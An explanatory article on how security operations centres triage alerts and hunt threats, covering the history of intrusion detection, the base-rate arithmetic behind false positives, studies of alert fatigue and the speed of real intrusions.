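# Failure modes of automated alert triage and threat hunting in security operations centres

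## What does a security operations centre do, and how did its work come to be automated?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, together with its tools, that monitors an organisation's computer systems for intrusions and responds to them. Large companies, universities and government departments usually run their own. Small businesses tend to assign the work to staff with other jobs, and organisations of any size can pay an outside company, called a managed security provider, to do it. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit research company MITRE, describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents, with further duties ranging from managing software weaknesses to studying known attackers.

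The world's thousands of security operations centres differ in structure, but staff in most of them spend more time reading than doing anything else. Computers, networks and applications produce telemetry, a running record of their own activity. Software searches the telemetry for suspicious patterns and issues alerts, and somebody then has to decide what each alert means. Engineers have automated this work piece by piece since the 1980s, though nearly every step also gave people more to read. They started with the search for odd behaviour and reached the decision about what an alert means in the mid-2020s.

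### The path of one alert

Suppose that at 02:14 a Word document on a finance clerk's laptop starts PowerShell, the scripting program that comes with Windows, and PowerShell downloads a file from an internet address the laptop has never contacted. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on each machine and records its activity, logs both as events. A typical centre collects tens or hundreds of millions of events a day, and nearly all of them reflect ordinary work.

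The EDR software forwards its records to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which stores the centre's telemetry, runs detection rules over it and makes it searchable. One rule raises an alert when an Office program starts a script interpreter. An engineer wrote it because intruders often send documents that cause this. The rule matches, and the SIEM adds an alert to a queue with the time, machine, user and severity score, but nobody knows yet whether anything is wrong.

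A first-tier analyst takes the alert from the queue and triages it, making the first decision on whether to dismiss it or escalate it for fuller investigation. The analyst looks up the clerk, the internet address and the file, and checks whether other laptops did the same thing. If it turns out, for example, that the finance department has an old template that fetches exchange rates overnight, the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate. This is called a benign trigger, and the analyst closes the alert. If the analyst finds no such explanation, they open a case and pass it on.

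First-tier analysts usually have one to fifteen minutes for each alert, and managers discourage longer inquiries because new alerts keep arriving. Second-tier analysts are more experienced and don't monitor the live queue. They investigate escalated cases to establish how the intruder got in, which accounts and machines the intruder reached, and what data the intruder took. This can take weeks. Some centres have a third tier for specialised work such as analysing malicious software, while others have a single group handle everything after triage.

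If the case turns out to be real, the team moves to containment, which means stopping the activity, here by isolating the laptop or disabling the clerk's account. The team may delay this if it still fears cutting off legitimate work, or judges that the remedy would disrupt the business more than the intrusion does. It may also wait because an intruder who is unaware of being watched reveals more about how far the intrusion extends. Some centres can disconnect a machine on their own authority, while others can only recommend it to the department that owns the machine. MITRE advises settling such powers in advance in a written charter signed by executives.

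Tiers save the time of scarce experts, but they make wrong dismissals hard to catch. When a first-tier analyst wrongly escalates an alert, a more experienced colleague rereads it and closes it, but usually nobody rereads an alert that the analyst dismisses. The least experienced people in the centre, who decide on each alert within minutes, therefore make the decisions that colleagues are least likely to correct.

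### Looking for intruders without an alert

Threat hunting is the search of telemetry for intruders who have triggered no rule and so never appear in the queue. A hunter starts with a hypothesis, such as that somebody has stolen an administrator's password. If so, the logs might show that administrator's account signing in to dozens of machines it had never used before. The hunter turns the hypothesis into a query, runs it in the SIEM, discards the results that have an innocent explanation and follows the rest into other records, often revising the hypothesis along the way.

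Some hunts uncover an incident. Others produce a new detection rule, so that the next intruder who uses the same method raises an alert. Many find nothing, which is hard to interpret because the network may be clean or the query may have been wrong. This uncertainty is the main practical difference from triage, where a first-tier analyst has a specific alert to judge and a queue that can, at least in principle, run out. A hunter has to choose where to look and when to stop. MITRE ranks hunting among the best ways to find adversaries who elude routine alerting, and recommends it for centres whose incident response is already mature.

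### From audit trails to agents

Early computer administrators who suspected an intrusion read the audit trail, the operating system's log of who did what, by hand. Dorothy Denning, then a computer scientist at SRI International, described how software could do the first reading. She presented "An Intrusion-Detection Model" at a symposium in 1986 and published the journal version in 1987. She hypothesised that people who abuse a system use it abnormally, so a program with a statistical profile of each user's normal behaviour could detect departures from it.

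In one of the model's simpler versions, the program computes the mean and standard deviation of some quantity, such as a user's failed logins per hour, and reports any new value more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of values fall that far out, whatever the data's distribution, or at most one in sixteen when *d* = 4. The method is attractive because it requires no knowledge of any particular attack, but it gives no information about motive. A security officer still had to find out whether an odd figure came from an intruder or from an employee with a deadline, and now received a steady supply of reports about honest users whose behaviour was unusual.

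Denning's model worked on computers' audit records. At the University of California, Davis, Todd Heberlein and his colleagues, including Dias, applied a similar idea to the traffic between machines. Their 1990 paper, *A network security monitor*, set out to build profiles of how a local network normally used its resources and compare current use against them. Heberlein was the main designer of the resulting program, the Network Security Monitor, which the university's profile *L. Todd Heberlein* credits as the first intrusion-detection system that attempted to monitor activity on a network.

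According to the timeline in TaoSecurity's *A Brief History of Network Security Monitoring* (2014), engineers connected the monitor in 1991 at a US defence site that was short of bandwidth and found that intruders accounted for 80 per cent of the traffic on the link. The following year Robert Mueller, then an assistant attorney general, warned the government's standards institute in a letter that the monitor might not be legal.

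The US Air Force built an organisation around the tool. In TaoSecurity's *Network Security Monitoring History* (2007), Richard Bejtlich, who worked in the Air Force Computer Emergency Response Team (AFCERT), writes that the team started in October 1992 and in 1993 worked with Heberlein to deploy a version of his monitor called Automated Security Incident Measurement (ASIM). Heberlein (2012), in *DIDS demo 1991*, adds that a contractor turned the university prototype into a product and that ASIM was, as far as he knows, the first intrusion-detection system on a global scale. ASIM covered 26 Air Force sites at the end of 1995, 55 a year later and more than 100 by the end of 1997.

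The Air Force had reason to hurry. GAO's *Information Security* (1996), testimony from the US government's audit office, reported that Defense Department computers may have been attacked about 250,000 times in the previous year and that the number was doubling annually, although the attacks could not be counted exactly.

AFCERT divided its work much as security operations centres do today. ASIM produced alerts, which one group of analysts read in near real time. Another group reviewed each day's records of network sessions, a task close to threat hunting. Both passed suspected intrusions to an Incident Response Team, which validated and investigated them. Software had taken over monitoring the network, but people still made every judgement about what the traffic meant. The new difficulties were staffing and coverage. TaoSecurity recounts that some base commanders installed their own internet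 links, which the sensors did not monitor.

Commercial monitoring developed over the same period. Counterpane Internet Security, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier co-founded in 1999, employed analysts to monitor its corporate customers' networks. In the spring of 2001 Bejtlich and another former AFCERT analyst opened an operation for private customers at Ball Aerospace, with 12 analysts working shifts around the clock. TaoSecurity calls it the first true commercial operation in network security monitoring, but this is a founder's claim and depends on a strict definition, which requires analysts to examine session records and the full content of traffic as well as alerts. The additional data gave the analysts more evidence to reason from. By the same account, one of the 12 detected the Code Red worm on 13 July 2001, six days before it struck the wider internet.

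By then a large organisation might own firewalls, antivirus software and intrusion sensors from several makers, each with its own screen. New products collected the records from all of these tools in one place, and in 2005 Mark Nicolett and Amrit Williams, analysts at the research firm Gartner, named the category security information and event management (SIEM). The name combined two older ones, security information management, for products that stored logs for later analysis, and security event management, for products that correlated events as they happened. A typical SIEM rule raises an alert when one host produces three failed logins within a minute.

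The SIEM took over the work of comparing one source with another, which analysts had done by switching between screens. People still had to write the rules and judge the alerts, which was still a lot of work. A rule that flags repeated failed logins, for example, can be triggered by an intruder guessing passwords or by a badly configured program that keeps retrying an old one. A centre can have hundreds or thousands of such rules, and somebody has to keep adjusting them to the organisation. Tuning also cannot remove one limit of these systems. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (Sahay, Eapen and colleagues, 2026) observes that dependence on predefined rules and existing signatures makes them weaker against new threats and against activity that looks suspicious only in context.

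Hunting became a named practice partly in response to that limit. In a 2011 magazine article, Bejtlich, by then at General Electric, urged security teams to "become a hunter" and look for intruders their tools had missed. Other practitioners adopted the word over the following years, and in 2020 the US standards institute NIST added threat hunting to its catalogue of security controls for federal systems. Hunting ran counter to the general trend towards automation, since it required experienced people to examine raw records again. They needed large amounts of searchable telemetry, which costs money to store.

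EDR supplied much of it. Gartner's Anton Chuvakin proposed a name for this class of software in 2013. Older antivirus programs mainly blocked files they recognised, whereas EDR kept a continuous record of which program started which, what files it wrote and where it connected. It also let an analyst in another country isolate a machine. MITRE considers endpoint data generally clearer than network traffic for detecting and confirming intrusions. The analyst in the example above relies on endpoint data to see that Word started PowerShell. But EDR also added its own alerts to the queue, and it made isolating a machine so easy that deciding when to do so became the hard part of containment.

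By the mid-2010s, analysts were spending much of their day on the same few lookups. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software automates these procedures. Gartner named the category in 2015 and gave it its present definition in 2017. A team writes a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that the software follows each time. When a phishing report arrives, for example, the software extracts the links, checks them against a list of known bad addresses, opens a ticket and, if a link is on the list, deletes the message from every mailbox. The software could not handle cases that the playbook's writer had not foreseen, so unusual alerts still went to analysts. Engineers also had to repair playbooks whenever a connected product changed.

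Language models made it possible to automate steps that nobody had written down in advance. Microsoft announced Security Copilot in March 2023. Analysts could ask it in ordinary English to summarise an alert or explain a script. Sahay and colleagues credit such products with making analysts more productive and class them as assistive tools. The analyst still reached the verdict, but now also had to judge whether the summary was accurate.

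Sahay and colleagues propose a system that automates more of the work. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild examples of normal traffic, first gives each piece of traffic an anomaly score. Traffic that it rebuilds badly is probably unlike anything in its training, and scores high. This resembles Denning's idea, with a neural network in place of the mean and standard deviation. A second component learns by trial and reward how to respond to windows of traffic. Only the flows with the highest priority go to a language model, which interprets them in context, and queries in the SIEM then check its interpretation. An analyst makes the final decision to block, allow or keep monitoring. Sahay and colleagues reserve this decision for people because AI agents may generalise poorly when conditions change quickly and information is incomplete. They tested the system on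 a public benchmark and simulated data, so the results don't show how well it would perform in a working centre.

By 2024 some vendors had gone further and were selling AI triage agents, which are language models that use tools to search the telemetry and then dismiss or escalate the alert themselves. A growing number of centres have adopted them since. The first-tier analyst's decision thus became a candidate for automation about four decades after Denning's model. People still handle the escalated cases, and they must now also check whether the alerts that no human read were safe to close, a duty that hardly existed before.

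### Counting right and wrong decisions

Checking the work of an agent or an analyst requires a way to count errors. An alert either belongs to an attack or does not, and triage either escalates or dismisses it, which gives four outcomes. The table counts these outcomes for an invented day on which 10,000 alerts arrive and 10 belong to attacks. One column describes a team that escalates 100 alerts, and the other describes a system that dismisses every alert.

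| Outcome | Decision | Part of an attack? | Team that escalates 100 | System that dismisses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct escalation (true positive) | Escalate | Yes | 8 | 0 |
| Needless escalation | Escalate | No | 92 | 0 |
| Missed attack (false negative) | Dismiss | Yes | 2 | 10 |
| Correct dismissal (true negative) | Dismiss | No | 9,898 | 9,990 |

In textbooks on classification, a needless escalation is a false positive. In a SOC, the term usually means any alert on activity that is not an attack, whatever the analyst does with it. On this day there are 9,990 false positives in the SOC sense, and the team escalates 92 of them.

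Three measures follow from the counts:

- Precision is the share of escalated alerts that belong to attacks. For the team it is 8 out of 100, or 8 per cent.
- Recall is the share of attack-related alerts that get escalated, here 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent.
- The miss rate is one minus recall, so 20 per cent.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here. The team makes 8 + 9,898 = 9,906 correct decisions, an accuracy of 99.06 per cent. The system that dismisses everything catches no attacks, yet it makes 9,990 correct decisions, an accuracy of 99.9 per cent. The cause is the low base rate, the share of alerts that are attack-related. Only 10 of the 10,000 alerts are, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the easy dismissals.

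Measuring recall identifies the useless system, because its recall is zero. But high recall alone doesn't show that a system is useful. A system that escalates all 10,000 alerts has perfect recall, but its precision is 0.1 per cent and the second tier still has to review the whole queue. A claim about a triage system's performance therefore means little unless it gives both recall and precision.

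Even together, the two figures cover only the alerts that arrived. Suppose attackers did 20 things worth noticing that day and the detection rules flagged 10 of them. The team caught 8 of those 10 in triage, but only 8 of the 20 overall, or 40 per cent. Catching the 10 that raised no alert would take better rules and threat hunting.

Recall is also much harder to measure than precision in a working centre. Investigators learn which of the 100 escalated alerts were real attacks through their normal work, but the two missed attacks are among the 9,900 dismissed alerts, which appear resolved. If a supervisor correctly reviewed a random sample of 500 dismissed alerts, there would be about a 90% chance that it contained neither missed attack.

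## Why are most alerts false, and what does that do to the people who read them?

Most alerts are false mainly because attacks are rare. Even if a detector wrongly flags only one harmless event in a thousand, a large organisation's computers produce so many harmless events that the false alerts far outnumber the attacks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson calculated how accurate a detector would have to be for its alarms to be credible.

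### The arithmetic of rare attacks

The invented day of 10,000 alerts can also be worked out from the events behind the alerts. In this version, the organisation's systems record 10 million events, of which 12 are malicious (instead of the 20 supposed earlier). The detector flags 10 of the 12 malicious events and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, which produces about 10,000 false alerts. Analysts therefore receive roughly 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are real, so the precision is 0.1 per cent.

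Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer for any set of rates. Write *I* for "the event belongs to an intrusion" and *A* for "the detector raises an alert". Then:

P(*I* | *A*) = P(*I*) × P(*A* | *I*) ÷ [P(*I*) × P(*A* | *I*) + P(not *I*) × P(*A* | not *I*)]

The left-hand side is the precision, the probability that an alert is real. On the right, P(*I*) is the base rate of malicious events, P(*A* | *I*) is the detector's recall, and P(*A* | not *I*) is its false alarm rate, the share of harmless events it flags. People often confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alerts that are false. In the example, the false alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, but 99.9 per cent of the alerts are false.

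The rule is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds of *I* after an alert = odds of *I* before it × P(*A* | *I*) ÷ P(*A* | not *I*)

The final fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly an alert points to an attack. Here it is 0.833 ÷ 0.001, or 833, which is strong evidence. But the odds that an event is malicious start at about 1 to 833,000, so the alert raises them to only 1 to 1,000.

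Raising recall so that the detector caught all 12 malicious events would increase precision only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would increase it to about 1 per cent. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only one harmless event in a million, a thousand times fewer than it does now.

Axelsson considered a much smaller site, with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who probably had other duties. He assumed a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in 10 records, so that 2 in every 100,000 records came from an intrusion. If the detector caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. With a recall of 70 per cent, 58 per cent would be real. But at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only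 about 2 per cent would be real even with perfect recall. He concluded that a detector's usefulness is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises intrusions.

Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests, including one that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Several detectors had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. These included all the anomaly detectors, which look for unusual behaviour, as Denning's model does. A few systems came close to the requirement, but in the DARPA tests detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors. Axelsson did not expect faster computers to help, because they would produce more records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

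The rarity of attacks inflates accuracy, and it also makes the absence of an alert look more reassuring than it is. In the running example, more than 99.9999 per cent of unflagged events are harmless, but that figure would be almost the same with the detector switched off.

Axelsson acknowledged that he had assumed the base rate and simplified detection to a yes-or-no decision on fixed batches of records. Real intrusions often leave many traces, and weighing them together during triage gives more evidence than a single alert does. The team in the earlier table escalated 8 of the 10 real alerts and 92 of the 9,990 false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 87. That raised the precision from 0.1 per cent in the queue to 8 per cent among the escalated cases. Detection can still work when the base rate is low, but most of the evidence has to come from work done after the alert.

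### A count from a working centre

Few centres let outsiders study their alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses 115.6 million network alerts recorded from April 2018 to July 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. NCSA has thousands of servers, more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine.

The researchers classified the 14.4 million alerts from the last 20 months, about 25,000 a day. They identified successful attacks from the centre's forensic reports, and failed attempts using a system that automatically blocks suspicious addresses, after removing the harmless activity it had also blocked. Two of the centre's analysts helped them identify benign triggers, and they accepted only clear cases.

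| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

One intrusion accounts for nearly all of the top row. In November 2021 an attacker entered a database server through an account that had no password, then used the server to scan other networks and guess passwords, which set off 1,101 alerts. The remaining 13 came from two other attacks. Without the database intrusion, about one alert in 1.1 million would have belonged to a successful attack. The per-alert rate therefore depends heavily on how many alerts a few intruders happen to set off.

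Yang and colleagues also found that four of the 11 successful attacks over the whole period produced no relevant network alert. Account owners noticed two of them, and other people or tools found the other two. Threat hunting is meant to find attacks that alerts miss.

Unusually, parts of NCSA's network are open to researchers around the world, which invites scanning and makes hostile connections harder to distinguish. The data are the most detailed count available, but they leave out alerts from endpoint software. In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), an annual survey by the security-training organisation SANS, 85 per cent of respondents named endpoint alerts as their main trigger for response.

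### Why published rates run from 40 to 99 per cent

The best-known false-positive rate, 99 per cent, comes from the title of a study that relied on practitioners' reports and did not count alerts. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners online and interviewed 21 people in seven security operations centres. They recruited through professional contacts, and most of the centres were British and in the security industry. One lead analyst told them that 99 per cent of the centre's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". Answers in the online survey varied widely. One respondent reported that one in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, while another reported 50 in every 200, a false-positive rate of 75 per cent.

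The researchers concluded that the 99 per cent were mostly benign triggers and that the figure did not measure how well the detection technology performed. One interviewee described a flood of alerts about outdated versions of Java. The rule correctly identified the versions as vulnerable, but many companies kept using them. The same interviewee had a customer that sold a product called a "drop table". Each sale triggered an alert for a database attack, because DROP TABLE is also the command that deletes a table. This was a detector error, because the rule matched the two words without regard to context.

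An engineer can correct a detector error by rewriting the rule, which helps every customer who uses it. Removing a benign trigger takes local knowledge, such as which supplier is testing the network this week or whether a customer's office closes on Fridays. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed one team that had investigated a sudden surge of network traffic before learning that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them. The team could have written an exception for the tool, but an exception would also hide any intruder who took over the machine it covered.

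Later papers repeat the number without distinguishing between the two. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, a proposal for triage by several AI agents, cite the interviews as evidence of false-positive rates approaching 99 per cent. In the same paragraph they cite industry reports that put the rate at 40 to 45 per cent. One of those reports came from Orca Security, which sells cloud-security software, and Wei and colleagues don't say how either report defined or measured a false positive. The low end of the published range is therefore weakly supported. They are more careful in their own dataset, which separates suspicious but expected behaviour from flawed rules, data errors and cases with too little evidence.

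Definitions alone can produce most of the spread. The NCSA alerts yield very different rates depending on what one calls false:

| Alerts counted as false | Share of the same 14.4 million alerts |
|---|---|
| Detector errors only | At most 24%, if every unknown alert was one |
| Known benign triggers | 49% |
| Benign triggers and unknown alerts | 73% |
| Everything except successful attacks | 99.99% |

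The share of alerts counted as false depends most on how failed attacks are classified. An alert about an outsider who guesses passwords and never gets in is accurate, but analysts rarely need to act on it. The figure for benign triggers also depends on what is counted. Yang and colleagues included about 2.5 million notices that a logging system had failed, which were not warnings of attack.

The proportion of false alerts also depends on the stage at which they are counted. On the invented day, 99.9 per cent of the alerts in the queue are false, compared with 92 per cent of the cases that reach the second tier. A manager who asks second-tier analysts how often they chase false leads will hear the lower figure. Products that combine several alerts into one alarm also change the count.

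Some of the alert volume comes from the way engineers write rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, reports significantly more unnecessary work from rules that detect an attack through an indirect sign, don't limit repeated alerts, or don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Broad rules also added work, but engineers write them deliberately to catch more variants of an attack. If a broader rule in the running example caught 11 malicious events instead of 10 but doubled the false alerts to 20,000, precision would fall by almost half, to 0.055 per cent. The extra detection would be useful only if analysts had time to find it among the false alerts.

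### Alerts that nobody reads

NCSA still had about 13,800 alerts a day after automatic blocking, far more than nine people could open one by one. Centres in this position filter alerts, handle them in groups or leave some without a decision.

Surveys suggest that security teams often leave alerts uninvestigated. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports a survey of 250 security professionals, whose teams left an average of 28 per cent of alerts uninvestigated. Sixty per cent said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a material incident. Prophet Security, which ran the survey, sells AI software for investigating alerts and benefits from a high number. In *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, Fuchs (2026) says that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated, and cites the 2025 SANS survey as finding that two-thirds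 of teams cannot keep pace. Survey answers are much weaker evidence than a count from a centre's own records.

Leaving alerts unread can greatly reduce detection. If the team in the running example left a random 28 per cent of its alerts unread, it would read about 7 of the 10 real ones. With a recall of 80 per cent, it would escalate fewer than 6, less than half of the day's 12 malicious events. Analysts don't choose at random, and 47 per cent of those surveyed by Alahmadi and colleagues said they went by severity ratings. A good rating would move real attacks towards the front of the queue, but would leave the least conspicuous intruders at the back.

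*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research review, defines alert fatigue as a state that emerges when a centre exceeds its own tolerance on measures such as the share of alerts that receive no decision and the share of benign alerts that analysts label malicious. These quantities are convenient to measure, but they mix a shortage of time with a change in attitude. A small team of well-rested analysts would also leave much of a long queue unread. Hiring more analysts would solve that team's problem, but it wouldn't necessarily help analysts who had stopped believing the alerts.

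### How false alarms affect judgement

Axelsson expected a security officer to ignore a detector that was usually wrong, even if the officer had time to check every alarm. He wanted at least half the alarms to be real, and thought even this target might be too lenient. Studies of people who supervised power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators would already have lost faith in a device if half its alarms were false. At the time, nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. He also recalled old advice to burglars to break in during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and react less.

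A far larger share of alerts are false today than Axelsson thought tolerable, yet analysts still read them. Interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that analysts lose trust in particular sources rather than in alerts generally. One incident responder had little respect for products whose makers would not reveal why an alarm had fired. Analysts had more trust in rules they had written for their own network, particularly those that required evidence from several systems.

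Analysts are also sometimes right to disbelieve alerts. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *M* the loss from missing an attack and *E* the loss from a needless escalation. An analyst should escalate when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *E*. If 10 of 10,000 alerts are real, evidence with a likelihood ratio of *L* gives odds of *L* to 999 that an alert is real, so the analyst should escalate when *L* is greater than 999 × *E*/*M*. If the loss from a missed attack is 10,000 times that from a needless escalation, the threshold is about 0.1, and the analyst should dismiss an alert only when the evidence clearly suggests it is false. If the loss is only 10 times as large, the threshold is about 100, and the analyst should dismiss almost every alert.

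Employers influence whether analysts lean towards dismissing alerts or escalating them. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some centres judge staff by the number of tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissal. At outside providers, where a missed attack can bring embarrassment or a fine, interviewees described colleagues who escalated too much to be on the safe side. When an analyst dismisses a real alert, the centre's incentives may therefore be as much a cause as the analyst's state of mind.

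Experiments can hold incentives constant and change only how often attacks occur. In *Hacking the Human*, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock (2018) gave each participant 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with attacks in 1, 5 or 20 per cent of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. This is known as the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The effect can therefore occur in a security task, though handling email differs from triage, and each participant in the 1 per cent group met only three attacks.

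In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (2023), Lucas Layman and William Roden had two groups judge simulated alarms. For one group, 50 per cent of the alarms were false, and for the other, 86 per cent were. The share of real alarms caught did not differ significantly between the groups. But the group with more false alarms was 40 per cent slower, and its precision was 47 per cent lower, comparing medians.

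The fall in precision is weaker evidence than it looks, because the higher share of false alarms could have caused it even if people's judgement had not changed. A reviewer who accepts 80 per cent of real alarms and 20 per cent of false ones would have a precision of 80 per cent if half the alarms were false, but only 39 per cent if 86 per cent were false. The extra time is better evidence that false alarms changed people's behaviour. The email experiment supports the central claim about alert fatigue, that false alarms make people miss real attacks, but the alarm experiment does not.

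Neither experiment closely matched the conditions in a SOC. Even in the group with more false alarms, 14 in every 100 alarms were real, compared with one in every 1,000 in the running example, and an experimental session cannot reproduce months of night shifts. The prevalence effect is a reason to expect analysts to miss a larger share of real alerts when only 0.1 per cent of alerts are real, but any estimate of how much larger is a guess.

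In a small study, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 employees of one centre to judge real alarms from their own workplace. The employees were right 83 per cent of the time but rarely gave a correct justification. If reviewers wrongly escalated 17 per cent of the false alerts on the invented day, the second tier would receive about 1,700 needless cases. An analyst who closes alerts correctly for the wrong reason may also close a real attack that looks similar.

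### Burnout and lost knowledge

Practitioners blame false alerts for workplace problems as well as mistakes. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) reports that false positives remain the leading operational burden. According to Security Magazine, 62 per cent of respondents to a 2022 survey on cloud-security alerts said that alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover, and 60 per cent said it had created friction inside the organisation. These are respondents' beliefs about why colleagues leave, and the actual causes may differ.

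The SANS surveys of security operations centres provide some indirect evidence. In Crowley's 2025 survey, 62 per cent of respondents said their organisation was not doing enough to retain its best people. Staff most commonly stayed for three to five years, and very few stayed for more than ten. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, which drew on 444 practitioners, Crowley (2026) found that meaningful work and career progression mattered most for keeping staff, while pay came fourth. This fits the idea that people leave because closing false alerts all day feels pointless.

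Poor management could explain it just as well. In the 2026 survey, 32 per cent of practitioners said management paid close attention to hiring and retention, compared with 59 per cent of security leaders. Earlier fieldwork by Sundaramurthy and colleagues, which Alahmadi and colleagues describe, also traced burnout to managerial problems such as the way employers assess analysts. Long queues and poor management often occur together, and surveys cannot easily separate their effects.

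When staff leave, puzzling alerts can become more common, because recognising a benign trigger takes knowledge that centres often fail to write down. Yang and colleagues ranked the most persistent attackers of NCSA and found that the top address, active on 573 days, was an external scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system and never documented. A newcomer has to investigate alerts that a colleague who remembers the scanner can dismiss at once.

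### Does fatigue explain the Target breach?

The 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target is the standard example of what false alarms can lead to. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target had installed a $1.6 million malware-detection system from the security company FireEye some months earlier. The system detected the intruders' malware and raised an alarm. Staff at Target's security operations centre in Bangalore escalated it to the centre in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Wei and colleagues cite the case as an example of people overlooking critical signals in the noise.

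Fatigue explains the failure only if somebody in Minneapolis saw the alarm and doubted it because earlier ones had been false. The first readers evidently took it seriously, since they passed it on. The failure came at the second stage, where alarms are fewer and more likely to be real. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest only that the alarm might have been treated with scepticism. They don't report how many escalations Minneapolis received, how many of the earlier ones were false, or whether anybody opened this one.

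Fatigue is a plausible explanation for what happened in Minneapolis, but the known facts don't establish it. The detector was new, and new detectors often produce many false alarms because nobody has tuned them yet, but staff had also had only a few months to learn to distrust it. Confusion between the two centres about who should act, or a shortage of time, would explain the same facts. Heavy noise also doesn't always hide an attack. On the day of the database intrusion at NCSA, analysts faced more than 16,000 unrelated alerts and still noticed the compromised server within hours, helped by the 1,100 alerts it had set off.

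False alarms more plausibly influenced an earlier decision by Target's staff to disable the FireEye system's automatic deletion of malicious files. Alahmadi and colleagues consider this a common choice, because most centres see too many false alarms to trust software to act without a person's approval. With the function enabled, the system might have removed the malware before anyone in Minneapolis had to decide whether to believe the alarm.

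## How quickly must defenders act, and what does automatic containment cost when it is wrong?

An automatic response like the one Target's staff switched off is most useful when intruders work faster than people can. Published figures for intruders' speed range from 22 seconds to more than a year, largely because they measure different intervals. Breakout time is the time from an intruder's first access until they first move to another machine, time to exfiltration is the time from first access until confirmed data theft, and dwell time is the time from first access until somebody detects the intruder.

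A team can end an intrusion by isolating one machine if it acts before breakout, the point at which the intruder moves from the first compromised machine to another. After breakout, the team has to find every machine and account the intruder has reached. Dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected, depends on the defenders as much as on the intruder, and statistics on it leave out intrusions that nobody finds.

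### How fast intruders move

The most widely quoted figures come from three companies that sell security products or services. CrowdStrike (2026), which makes endpoint software, publishes breakout times. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives times to exfiltration from cases handled by Unit 42, the company's incident-response team. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, gives dwell times.

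| Measure | Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average breakout time, criminal intrusions | CrowdStrike | About 48 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Time to exfiltration, fastest quarter of cases | Palo Alto Networks | 285 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Time to exfiltration, median | Palo Alto Networks | – | 2 days |
| Dwell time, median | Mandiant | 11 days | 14 days |

The 48-minute figure is calculated from CrowdStrike's statement that intruders were 65 per cent faster in 2025. CrowdStrike reports that the fastest breakout took 27 seconds and that, in another intrusion, data began to leave within four minutes of first access. The company relies on observations by its own threat hunters and analysts, but its announcement does not give the number of cases behind the average or how the company chose them. The average also covers only criminals who moved to a second machine.

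Some intruders can now steal data without spreading to a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group, which the company calls SNARKY SPIDER, that phones employees, tricks them into giving up their single sign-on accounts and copies data from online business applications. The group has gone from account takeover to theft in under five minutes. To stop the theft, the security team has to disable the account or end its sessions. Isolating the employee's laptop would not help, because the data goes straight from the application to the intruder's own computer.

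Palo Alto Networks is more open about how it selected its cases. Its report covers more than 750 cases from October 2024 to September 2025, all serious enough for the client's own SOC to call for help. The company says that its clients increasingly tend to be large organisations with mature security, and that it emphasised cases that reveal new trends. An intrusion that a SOC stopped in ten minutes would never have reached Unit 42, so the figures describe intruders who had already got past some of the client's defences.

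The fall from 285 to 72 minutes also makes the change look larger than it was. The share of intruders who took data within an hour rose only from 19 per cent in 2024 to 22 per cent in 2025. Few cases in 2024 took between one and five hours, so a small shift in the distribution moved the cutoff for the fastest quarter a long way. The finding that about a fifth of these thefts happen within an hour is more reliable than the claim that attacks became four times faster.

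Mandiant's figures come from its consultants' investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Mandiant attributes the rise in dwell time to a larger number of slow cases, so the rise is compatible with the fall in breakout time. Espionage intrusions had a median dwell time of 122 days, as did cases of North Koreans who obtained IT jobs under false identities. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted 393 days on average, so an organisation that keeps logs for 90 days could not look up how the intruder got in.

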